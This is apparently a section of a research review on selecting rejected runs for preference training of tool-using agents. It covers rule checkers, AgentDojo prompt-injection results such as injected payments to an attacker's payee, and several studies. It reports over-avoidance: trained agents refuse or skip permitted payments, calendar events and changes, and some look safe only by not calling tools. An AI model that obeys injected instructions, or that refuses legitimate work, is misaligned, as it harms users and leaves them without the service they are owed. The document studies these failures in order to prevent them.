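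When a judge supplies the labels, large gaps have a clear advantage. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) uses a language model as the judge and compares three sets of 5,000 pairs, in which the scores differ by at least 3 points, by 2 points and by 1 point. The models trained on the widest gaps consistently did better than those trained on smaller ones. The paper attributes this to the judge's errors, which are less likely to swap the chosen and rejected responses when the gap is wide.

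A larger gap can greatly reduce how often the judge ranks a pair the wrong way round. Suppose the error in the judge's score difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge would then reverse 16% of pairs whose true gap is 1 point, but only about 0.1% of those whose true gap is 3. Plaut's requirement of a 2-point safety gap gives similar protection but also excludes violations that the judge considers slight.

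A large gap can work better than the largest possible one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generates 200 responses per prompt and scores them with a reward model. Pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean score usually worked better than the common practice of pairing the best with the worst. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the win rate on a chat benchmark by about 3 points, to 48.18%. Pairs with small gaps did poorly, but they still didn't make the model worse than it was before DPO.

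*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) also gives a theoretical argument for large gaps. It derives a tighter bound on how fast DPO converges when both the rewards and the model's probabilities differ widely and in the same direction. But fast convergence on pairs the model already ranks correctly doesn't teach it the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. In the chat safety experiment, training on the GPT-4o pairs converged very quickly but left the model poorly protected.

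#### Removing difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs do harm even when their labels are correct, because they are too difficult for the model. They count a pair as learned once its DPO margin stays above 0.4. Across ten runs on each of four models, with different training data and random seeds, the models learned held-out pairs in much the same order.

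Finding that order takes a lot of compute, so their method, Selective DPO, uses a measure that takes less. It splits the data in half, trains a model on one half with DPO, and computes the loss on each pair in the other half. It repeats this with three different splits, averages the losses for each pair, discards the pairs with the highest averages, and trains on the rest from easiest to hardest.

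On UltraFeedback, the general chat dataset, they kept the easiest half. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was:

| Model | Ordinary DPO | DPO after correcting labels with a reward model | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.5% | 13.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 15.9% | 25.3% |

Selective DPO's benefit comes mainly from removing the difficult pairs, since shuffling the easy ones made little difference. Some of the benefit may come from length, because Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers. But it still led in the benchmark's length-corrected scores, both with Mistral (27.1% against 15.1%) and with Llama (24.9% against 18.2%).

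To check whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of another dataset. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs. This rules out that nearly all of them were mislabelled, but not that a third were, because reversing every label would then have left two thirds wrong. The small gain from correcting labels with a reward model is better evidence that mislabelling isn't the main problem, at least if the reward model is accurate.

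Larger models handled more difficult data. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A near miss that is too difficult for a small agent might therefore be useful for a larger one.

Selective DPO could also easily discard near misses because a filter based on DPO loss can reject a pair as too hard to learn when its two texts just differ very little. Gao and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$, so the model margin must rise by 40 to produce a DPO margin of 0.4. Suppose training on other banking pairs raises the model margin for the NF Collections pair from −9 to 10. The agent used to prefer the wrong payment by 8,000 to 1 and now prefers the right one by 22,000 to 1, which is all the developers wanted. But the DPO margin is only 0.19 and the loss is 0.60, not far below the 0.69 of an untrained model. Two long texts in different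 styles could reach a much lower loss because they differ at many tokens.

### Different senses of margin

Part of the disagreement disappears once the labelled gap, the model margin and the DPO margin are kept apart:

| Study | Quantity | Pairs it favours |
|---|---|---|
| *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* | Labelled gap | Large |
| *Finding the Sweet Spot* | Labelled gap | Large, but not the largest |
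| Gong and colleagues | Model margin | Small |
| Gao and colleagues | DPO margin after training on other pairs | Large |

A pair can have a large labelled gap and a small model margin if it contains an error that the judge considers clearly wrong but the model is still prone to make. *Less is More* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a reward model's gap and the DPO margin, and the reward model ranked many pairs the opposite way from a trained model that separated them well. The labelled gap also depends on which reward model is used. Pairs with the widest gap under one could be ambiguous under another that performed about equally well on a standard benchmark.

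Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine two of these quantities. Their "alignment potential" is the size of the labelled gap minus the size of the DPO margin:

$$
|\Delta r|-|m|.
$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and $m$ is the DPO margin. The reasoning is that ideal training would make $\Delta r$ and $m$ equal, so the score measures how much the model still has to learn. In a preliminary test, Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 40% of pairs. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B learned more from these than from pairs selected by $\Delta r$ or $m$ alone.

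The absolute values guard against wrong labels. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the model favored the correct one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the average. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

The same guard would discard some useful safety pairs. If the reward model had been right and the model being trained had been wrong by the same amounts, the score would still be 0.7, even though training should correct this error. Developers have less reason to use the absolute values when a program or a known edit guarantees the label.

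Switching from the DPO margin to the model margin can also reverse the ranking. In the invented banking figures, the labelled gap is 2 for the near miss and 3 for the blatant failure, and both have a DPO margin of 0.5. If we treat the judge's scores as rewards on the same scale, the alignment potential is 1.5 for the near miss and 2.5 for the blatant failure, so a developer would train first on the blatant failure, in which the agent empties the account. But the DPO margin doesn't reflect how unlikely the agent already was to do that. If we use a tenth of the model margin instead, the near miss scores 1.6 and the blatant failure −0.3, so the near miss comes first.

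Papers that define the gap the same way also disagree. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the DPO margin, as Selective DPO does, but recommends keeping the pairs where it is small. It argues that these pairs have larger gradients because, among correctly ranked pairs, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is highest when the margin is near zero. The weight is highest there, but most of the gradient in a close pair cancels.

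Differences in label reliability may explain more of the conflict. Jin and colleagues found that harder rejected answers worked better in a mathematics experiment, where the problems had known solutions. LocalAlign's labels follow from how Gong and colleagues build the data. The studies that favour large labelled gaps rely on judges or reward models, which make most of their mistakes on close pairs. But this explanation doesn't fit Gao and colleagues' results well, because correcting labels barely helped.

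The best setting also depends on the dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) varies the gap threshold above which pairs lose influence. Setting it too high led to repetitive text and much worse results on data with generally small gaps, while setting it too low weakened performance on data with large gaps. A threshold tuned on chat data may therefore be wrong for agent runs, whose pairs can differ by one payee's name or by a thousand tokens.

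In safety training, a large labelled gap can also mean either that the judge is more certain the rejected run is worse or that it considers the harm more severe. A program can verify with certainty that paying NF Collections breaks the payee rule, even if a judge rates the harm as slight. Developers who want clean labels should therefore select for certainty, because selecting for severity would remove near misses along with labelling mistakes. None of these selection studies trained an agent with tools, so we don't yet know how such a filter would affect rule violations.

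## A controlled comparison of which failures to reject

Yu trained a tool-using agent with a method called Policy-Verified Self-Training and varied only how the rejected runs were selected. Every version of the preference training started from the same weights and drew its chosen runs from the same set. The rejected runs always came from the agent's own attempts.

### The rule checker

The experiment uses three areas of AgentDojo: banking, travel and office work. A program checks every tool call against the page of written rules for that area. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes how to build such a program. A language model reads each sentence of the written rules five times and proposes rules in a fixed format. A majority vote keeps the stable proposals, and simple tests repair or remove those that couldn't work. For example, one proposed rule for a shop blocked every tool, including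 those that look up customers, until the agent had identified the customer. The tests caught 37% of the proposals for an airline and 13% for a shop.

The finished checker doesn't use a language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same record. That lets developers replay stored runs through it and find every call it would have refused.

In banking, the checker blocks a payment if the user never named the payee and the payee doesn't appear in the account's history. It keeps the user's messages separate from tool results, so a planted note that the user has approved a transfer has no effect. The banking assistant may therefore pay Northfield Energy but not NF Collections. If the account had paid NF Collections before, the checker would allow the payment, even if an attacker had asked for it.

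### Four kinds of rejected run

Yu collected 2,351 runs from Qwen3-8B, some with an attack and some without. He first fine-tuned the agent on 158 runs that completed the user's task without a forbidden call. He then used the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, which also included a supervised term on the chosen runs.

The chosen run in each pair was a compliant success. For the rejected run, he tried four sources:

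- **Violation-free failures:** the agent failed the task but made no forbidden call.
- **Any failures:** the agent failed the task, whether or not it broke a rule. About 55% of these runs contained a violation.
- **Successful attacks:** the attacker reached the goal, according to AgentDojo's own test. About 54% of these runs contained a violation.
- **Rule violations:** the agent made at least one call that the checker would refuse.

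He cut the first three kinds at a random turn but cut the rule violations at the forbidden call, so a rejected banking run would end with the payment to NF Collections. A random cut can fall before the forbidden call and leave the rejected text without a violation.

### Results on held-out tasks

The test used 23 user tasks that training had left out, each combined with every attacker goal for its area. The goals themselves had appeared in training. Each model completed between 230 and 255 of the 255 cases, and the rest exceeded the model's context limit. The checker didn't block any calls during these tests:

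| Training | Pairs | Runs that broke a rule | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning on compliant successes | | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Then DPO against violation-free failures | 73 | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Then DPO against any failures | 93 | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Then DPO against successful attacks | 113 | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
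| Then DPO against rule violations | 113 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The figures for successful attacks come from a single training run, and those for the other trained models are averages of three. Repeated runs differed little, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points for the agent trained against rule violations. But the repeats changed only the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. They reused the same sampled runs and pairs, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a fresh sample of the agent's errors.

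DPO left the agent no more compliant than fine-tuning alone when the rejected runs were failures that broke no rules. It improved compliance only when rejected runs contained violations, and the trained agent broke fewer rules as more of the runs did.

The violation-free version had fewer pairs, but that doesn't explain its poor result. When Yu cut the rule-violation set to 73 pairs as well, the agent from a single training run broke a rule in only 6.2% of its runs, compared with 9.2% for the full set in the matching training run. Even 28 pairs lowered the rate to 17.3%, from 29.5% after fine-tuning. However, the smaller sets didn't have the same mix of areas as the violation-free set, which had only 6 banking pairs, compared with 30 in the full rule-violation set.

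There are few test tasks, so the uncertainty is large. To measure it, he resampled whole user tasks along with all their attacks, using the 230 cases that every model completed. Rejecting rule violations instead of violation-free failures lowered the share of rule-breaking runs by 26.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 11.0 to 44.9. Rejecting them instead of successful attacks lowered it by 12.5 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 28.9.

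This second advantage also depends on a measure the checker defines. The checker selected the rejected runs and then scored the trained agent, so any gap in its rules affects both the selection and the scores. For example, its rules for travel calendar events and email deletion require only that the user asked for some change, not for that particular one, so an injected deletion can count as compliant. AgentDojo's attack success rate doesn't depend on the checker, and by that measure three of the four kinds of rejected run worked about equally well. A developer who cared only about these attacks would have little reason to prefer rule violations, and the agent completed more tasks when the rejected runs were failures of any kind.

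#### Where to cut the rejected run

The rule violations differed from the other rejected runs in where they ended as well as in how Yu selected them. To separate the two, he trained one agent on the same violating runs cut at a random turn. He trained this version only once, so the table compares it with the matching single run of each of the other two:

| Rejected runs | Cut | Rule-breaking runs, all cases | Same, 230 shared cases |
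|---|---|---|---|
| Any failures | Random | 19.5% | 20.4% |
| Rule violations | Random | 16.9% | 13.0% |
| Rule violations | At the forbidden call | 9.2% | 6.1% |

On the shared cases, cutting at the forbidden call lowered the rate by 6.9 points, but the interval runs from 0.0 to 17.3, so there may be no gain. The cut could also explain much of the advantage over using failures of any kind. When both sets were cut at random, selecting violations helped by 7.4 points on the shared cases but only 2.6 points on all cases.

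The random cut probably understates the value of selecting violations, because it removes the forbidden call from some of the rejected texts. A cut at a plausible place didn't help when the run had been selected for another reason. Cutting successful attacks at their first data-changing call made no clear difference.

#### New attacks, new tasks and a second model

The gain persisted under a second attack template, worded differently from the one used in training. Violations fell from 37.7% to 11.0%, and attack success from 14.3% to 1.2%. Both templates are fixed texts, and Yu didn't test attacks that adapt to the model. Such attacks broke Meta-SecAlign after it had done well against fixed ones.

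He also trained an agent on banking and travel alone and tested it on office work. Violations fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% of an agent trained on all three areas. Most of the improvement came from sending email and creating calendar events, which the travel area also includes. On file deletion, which travel doesn't include, the share of runs with a violation rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. Office work was new to the agent, but he had written the checker's travel and office rules with the attackers' goals in mind.

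Safety results were similar for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with violations falling from 37.3% to 10.2% in one training run. Task completion dropped more than it did for the larger model, from 48.6% to 38.0%. The experiment comes from a single-author preprint from October 2026 and covers only these two small models from one family, so other groups still need to repeat it.

### Learning the rule or avoiding the tool

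To find out whether the agent could tell permitted calls from forbidden ones or had merely become reluctant to use its tools, Yu took 41 points in the training runs where the same tool could serve a permitted or a forbidden target. At each point, the agent wrote one turn. Converted from percentages to counts, the results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | Permitted call | Forbidden call | Neither |
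|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 23 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning on compliant successes | 4 | 17 | 20 |
| DPO against violation-free failures | 9 | 18 | 14 |
| DPO against any failures | 10 | 9 | 22 |
| DPO against successful attacks | 7 | 7 | 27 |
| DPO against rule violations, random cut | 7 | 0 | 34 |
| DPO against rule violations | 10 | 0 | 31 |

Forbidden calls fell from 56.1% to 0.0%, and permitted calls rose slightly, from 19.5% to 24.4%, so the agent didn't simply stop calling these tools. But the number of times it made neither call tripled, so most of the forbidden calls were replaced by no call at all. One turn can't show whether the agent would have made the permitted call later.

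Of the 41 starting points, 13 also appear in the rejected runs used for training, which makes the test somewhat easier for this agent. The smaller model had no such overlap, and its forbidden calls also fell from 8 to zero, while its permitted calls rose from 6 to 10.

The agent's skill was uneven across tools. All ten permitted calls were payments or emails. It never reserved a hotel or created a calendar event, whether or not the rules allowed it. The same pattern appeared on the held-out tasks, where these are the calls per 100 attacked runs, before any training and after DPO against rule violations:

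| Action | Permitted calls, before → after | Forbidden calls, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Send money (banking) | 24.4 → 2.2 | 91.1 → 0.0 |
| Create a calendar event (travel) | 16.7 → 0.0 | 21.4 → 0.0 |
| Create a calendar event (office) | 3.2 → 0.0 | 25.8 → 8.6 |
| Create a file (office) | 8.4 → 8.0 | No rule applies |
| Append to a file (office) | 9.0 → 8.0 | No rule applies |

Losing some of the permitted payments did not hurt the user. An attacker had requested some of the earlier permitted payments, which went to a payee in the account's history, and banking task completion stayed at 40.0%.

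In travel, avoidance did reduce usefulness. Task completion fell from 14 of 42 cases (33.3%) to 7 (16.7%). Both held-out travel tasks that require changing data need a calendar event. The untrained agent completed 9 of the 14 attacked cases for these two tasks, and the trained agent completed none. On the other travel tasks, the trained agent did slightly better than the untrained one.

This failure does not show in the average across all three areas. The completion rate for tasks that require a change was 21.5% before training and 21.1% after, because an improvement in office work offset the loss in travel.

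### Why permitted examples matter

Yu proposes that, to avoid this problem, the training data must show a guarded action in both permitted and forbidden contexts. If every payment in the data is forbidden, "don't pay payees the user hasn't named" and "don't pay anyone" fit the data equally well, so training with DPO doesn't favor the narrower rule.

A simple model of the banking payment shows the effect. Suppose the agent's logit for paying, relative to not paying, is the sum of two parts. One part applies to every payment, and the other applies only when the user hasn't named the payee. They start at 1 and 0, so the agent pays 73% of the time in either case. Training against a payment to an unnamed payee lowers both parts equally, because both contribute to it. Training toward a payment to a named payee raises only the general part. If training stops once the agent pays unnamed payees 5%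 of the time, the results are:

| Payments in the training pairs | Pays a named payee | Pays an unnamed payee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| Only forbidden ones, as rejected actions | 27% | 5% |
| Forbidden ones rejected and permitted ones chosen, with equal total push | 73% | 5% |

In the second row, the logit for an unnamed payee has to fall by 4, and each part contributes 2. The general part drops to −1, so the agent makes far fewer permitted payments, even though no pair rejected a permitted payment. In the third row, the pushes on the general part cancel, so the entire fall comes from the part that applies to unnamed payees.

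Yu's banking data resembles the second row. None of its compliant successes included a payment made with the send-money tool, and the trained agent almost stopped using that tool. In office work, the agent still used the unguarded file tools nearly as much as before training.

Having both kinds of example isn't always enough. The wider collection of travel runs contained 25 permitted calendar events, and the agent still stopped creating them, though some of those 25 may come from 994 extra runs that the main training didn't use. Yu then rebuilt the pairs from the wider collection and limited each tool's rejected calls to twice its permitted uses. Overall task completion rose to 43.9%, with 11.0% of runs breaking a rule, but travel completion stayed at 16.7% and the agent still completed none of the tasks that needed a calendar event. The new set had only 3 office pairs instead of 26, so the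 gain in office work may have come from having fewer pairs rather than a better balance.

#### Requested actions that the checker refused

The checker was one reason for the missing examples. It would have refused a call in 71 of the 570 successful training runs, and in 26 of those the user had requested the refused action. Some of these 26 came from a banking task, paying a bill by its file name, and they were the only successful training runs that used the send-money tool. In office work, the checker refused some requested calendar events and a file share because the user hadn't spelled out a title, participant or file identifier.

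These 26 runs didn't become rejected examples, because their tasks had no compliant success to pair them with. But Yu also excluded them from the chosen runs, so the agent never practised the payments from which it would have learned when paying was allowed. Judges can cause a similar loss when they mislabel correct runs.

A looser rule would risk letting attacks through. Yu and colleagues compared their checker with Progent, a defence that has a language model write permissions for each user request. If the user just asks the agent to pay a bill, the request doesn't specify which account should get the money. On the banking tasks, 16 attacks got past Progent, 12 of them in two tasks of this kind. The checker stopped all payments to the attacker's account in those tasks, but it also blocked payment of the genuine bill in the file, because a real bill can't be distinguished from a forged one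 using the record alone.

Some of the checker's refusals are mistakes. It detects whether the user requested a change by searching for any of twelve words and phrases, including "schedule" and "change". In one held-out travel task, the user asks the agent to "add an event", but "add" isn't on the list. With the checker active, the untrained agent completed 21.4% of the travel tasks that required a change, down from 64.3% without it.

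Yu recommends replaying the agent's original runs through the checker before training, to find which of the agent's actions the checker refuses. Yu and colleagues found an extreme case this way in a telecom test. The written rules told the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the checker blocked requests when the bill was overdue. It would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Using the checker's rule to choose rejected actions would have trained the agent against correct requests.

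### The agent that stopped making changes

The worst over-avoidance occurred in the airline part of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Its rules require, for example, that the agent get the customer's confirmation before cancelling a reservation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that the benchmark separates tools that only read data from tools that change it, so anyone can count how often an agent uses the latter.

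Yu first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful runs, many of them from a larger model, and then ran DPO with 91 pairs. This time a set of 16 handwritten rules supplied the verdicts. Each result comes from one training run and 60 test conversations:

| Training | Tasks passed | Changes per conversation | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 3.20 | 88.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.0% | 0.78 | 46.8% |
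| Then DPO, rejected runs chosen without the rules | 30.0% | 0.40 | 41.7% |
| Then DPO against rule violations | 31.7% | 0.00 | No changes made |

The last agent broke no rules because it never changed anything. Its pass rate was still higher than the untrained agent's because some tasks, such as denying a refund for a non-refundable ticket, require no change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. A pass rate near 30% is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do the job.

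Yu attributes this to the rejected runs consisting mostly of the same kinds of change that the tasks require. In AgentDojo, an attacker often asks for something unrelated to the user's request, so the agent can refuse it and still finish the task. An airline agent that cancels without confirmation takes the right action too early. To learn to wait, it needs examples of the same cancellation after the customer has agreed.

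### Over-avoidance in other experiments

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning that penalizes forbidden actions. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls it the inaction trap. If the agent gets penalties but no reward for completing the task, its best strategy is to do nothing. In the paper's test of this setup, task success fell to zero in every training run.

Penalties don't always have this effect. Li and Shi penalized destructive commands when training Qwen3-4B on shell tasks, but they also kept the task reward, gave credit for the compliant action and included a few scripted demonstrations of it. Their model averaged 0.66 harmful actions per attempt, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only on task success, and took about three times as many productive actions. Both models completed only around a tenth of the tasks, so the result is weak evidence about more capable agents. Yu's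 chosen runs all complete the user's task, so they play a similar role to the task reward, but in banking none of them gave credit for using the send-money tool correctly.

An agent's safety score can also improve without any training if the agent avoids calling tools. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), a DeepSeek model appeared safer when the prompt encouraged it to use tools, mainly because the share of interactions with no tool calls rose from 7.3% to 35.4%. Such interactions automatically count as safe, and excluding them removed most of the difference. Reports of safety training therefore need to count permitted calls as well as forbidden ones.

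Yu's comparison includes no scripted negatives, so it can't show whether training on an agent's own errors works better than training on scripted ones. It also doesn't separate near misses from blatant failures among the rejected runs. The closest scripted counterpart is an experiment in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, in which the researchers made most of the rejected actions by applying fixed rules to correct runs. In one type of rejected action, the agent deletes something when it should ask for confirmation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and then continued with DPO, while a control model had the same number of further steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

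They tested both models on 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools hadn't appeared in training. DPO reduced the number of unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds from 24 to 5, but task success also fell, from 83.7% to 67.1%. Another method, which directly lowers the probability of rejected tokens, reduced task success most where a permitted action resembled a rejected one. After training penalized handling items one at a time when a single call could handle them all, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

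Chosen examples can cause over-avoidance too. In a separate test with no rejected actions, the training data included tasks where the necessary tool was missing and the correct response was to decline. After this training, Falcon3-3B's tool calls in the shop fell from 6.20 per task to 0.01, and its success rate halved.
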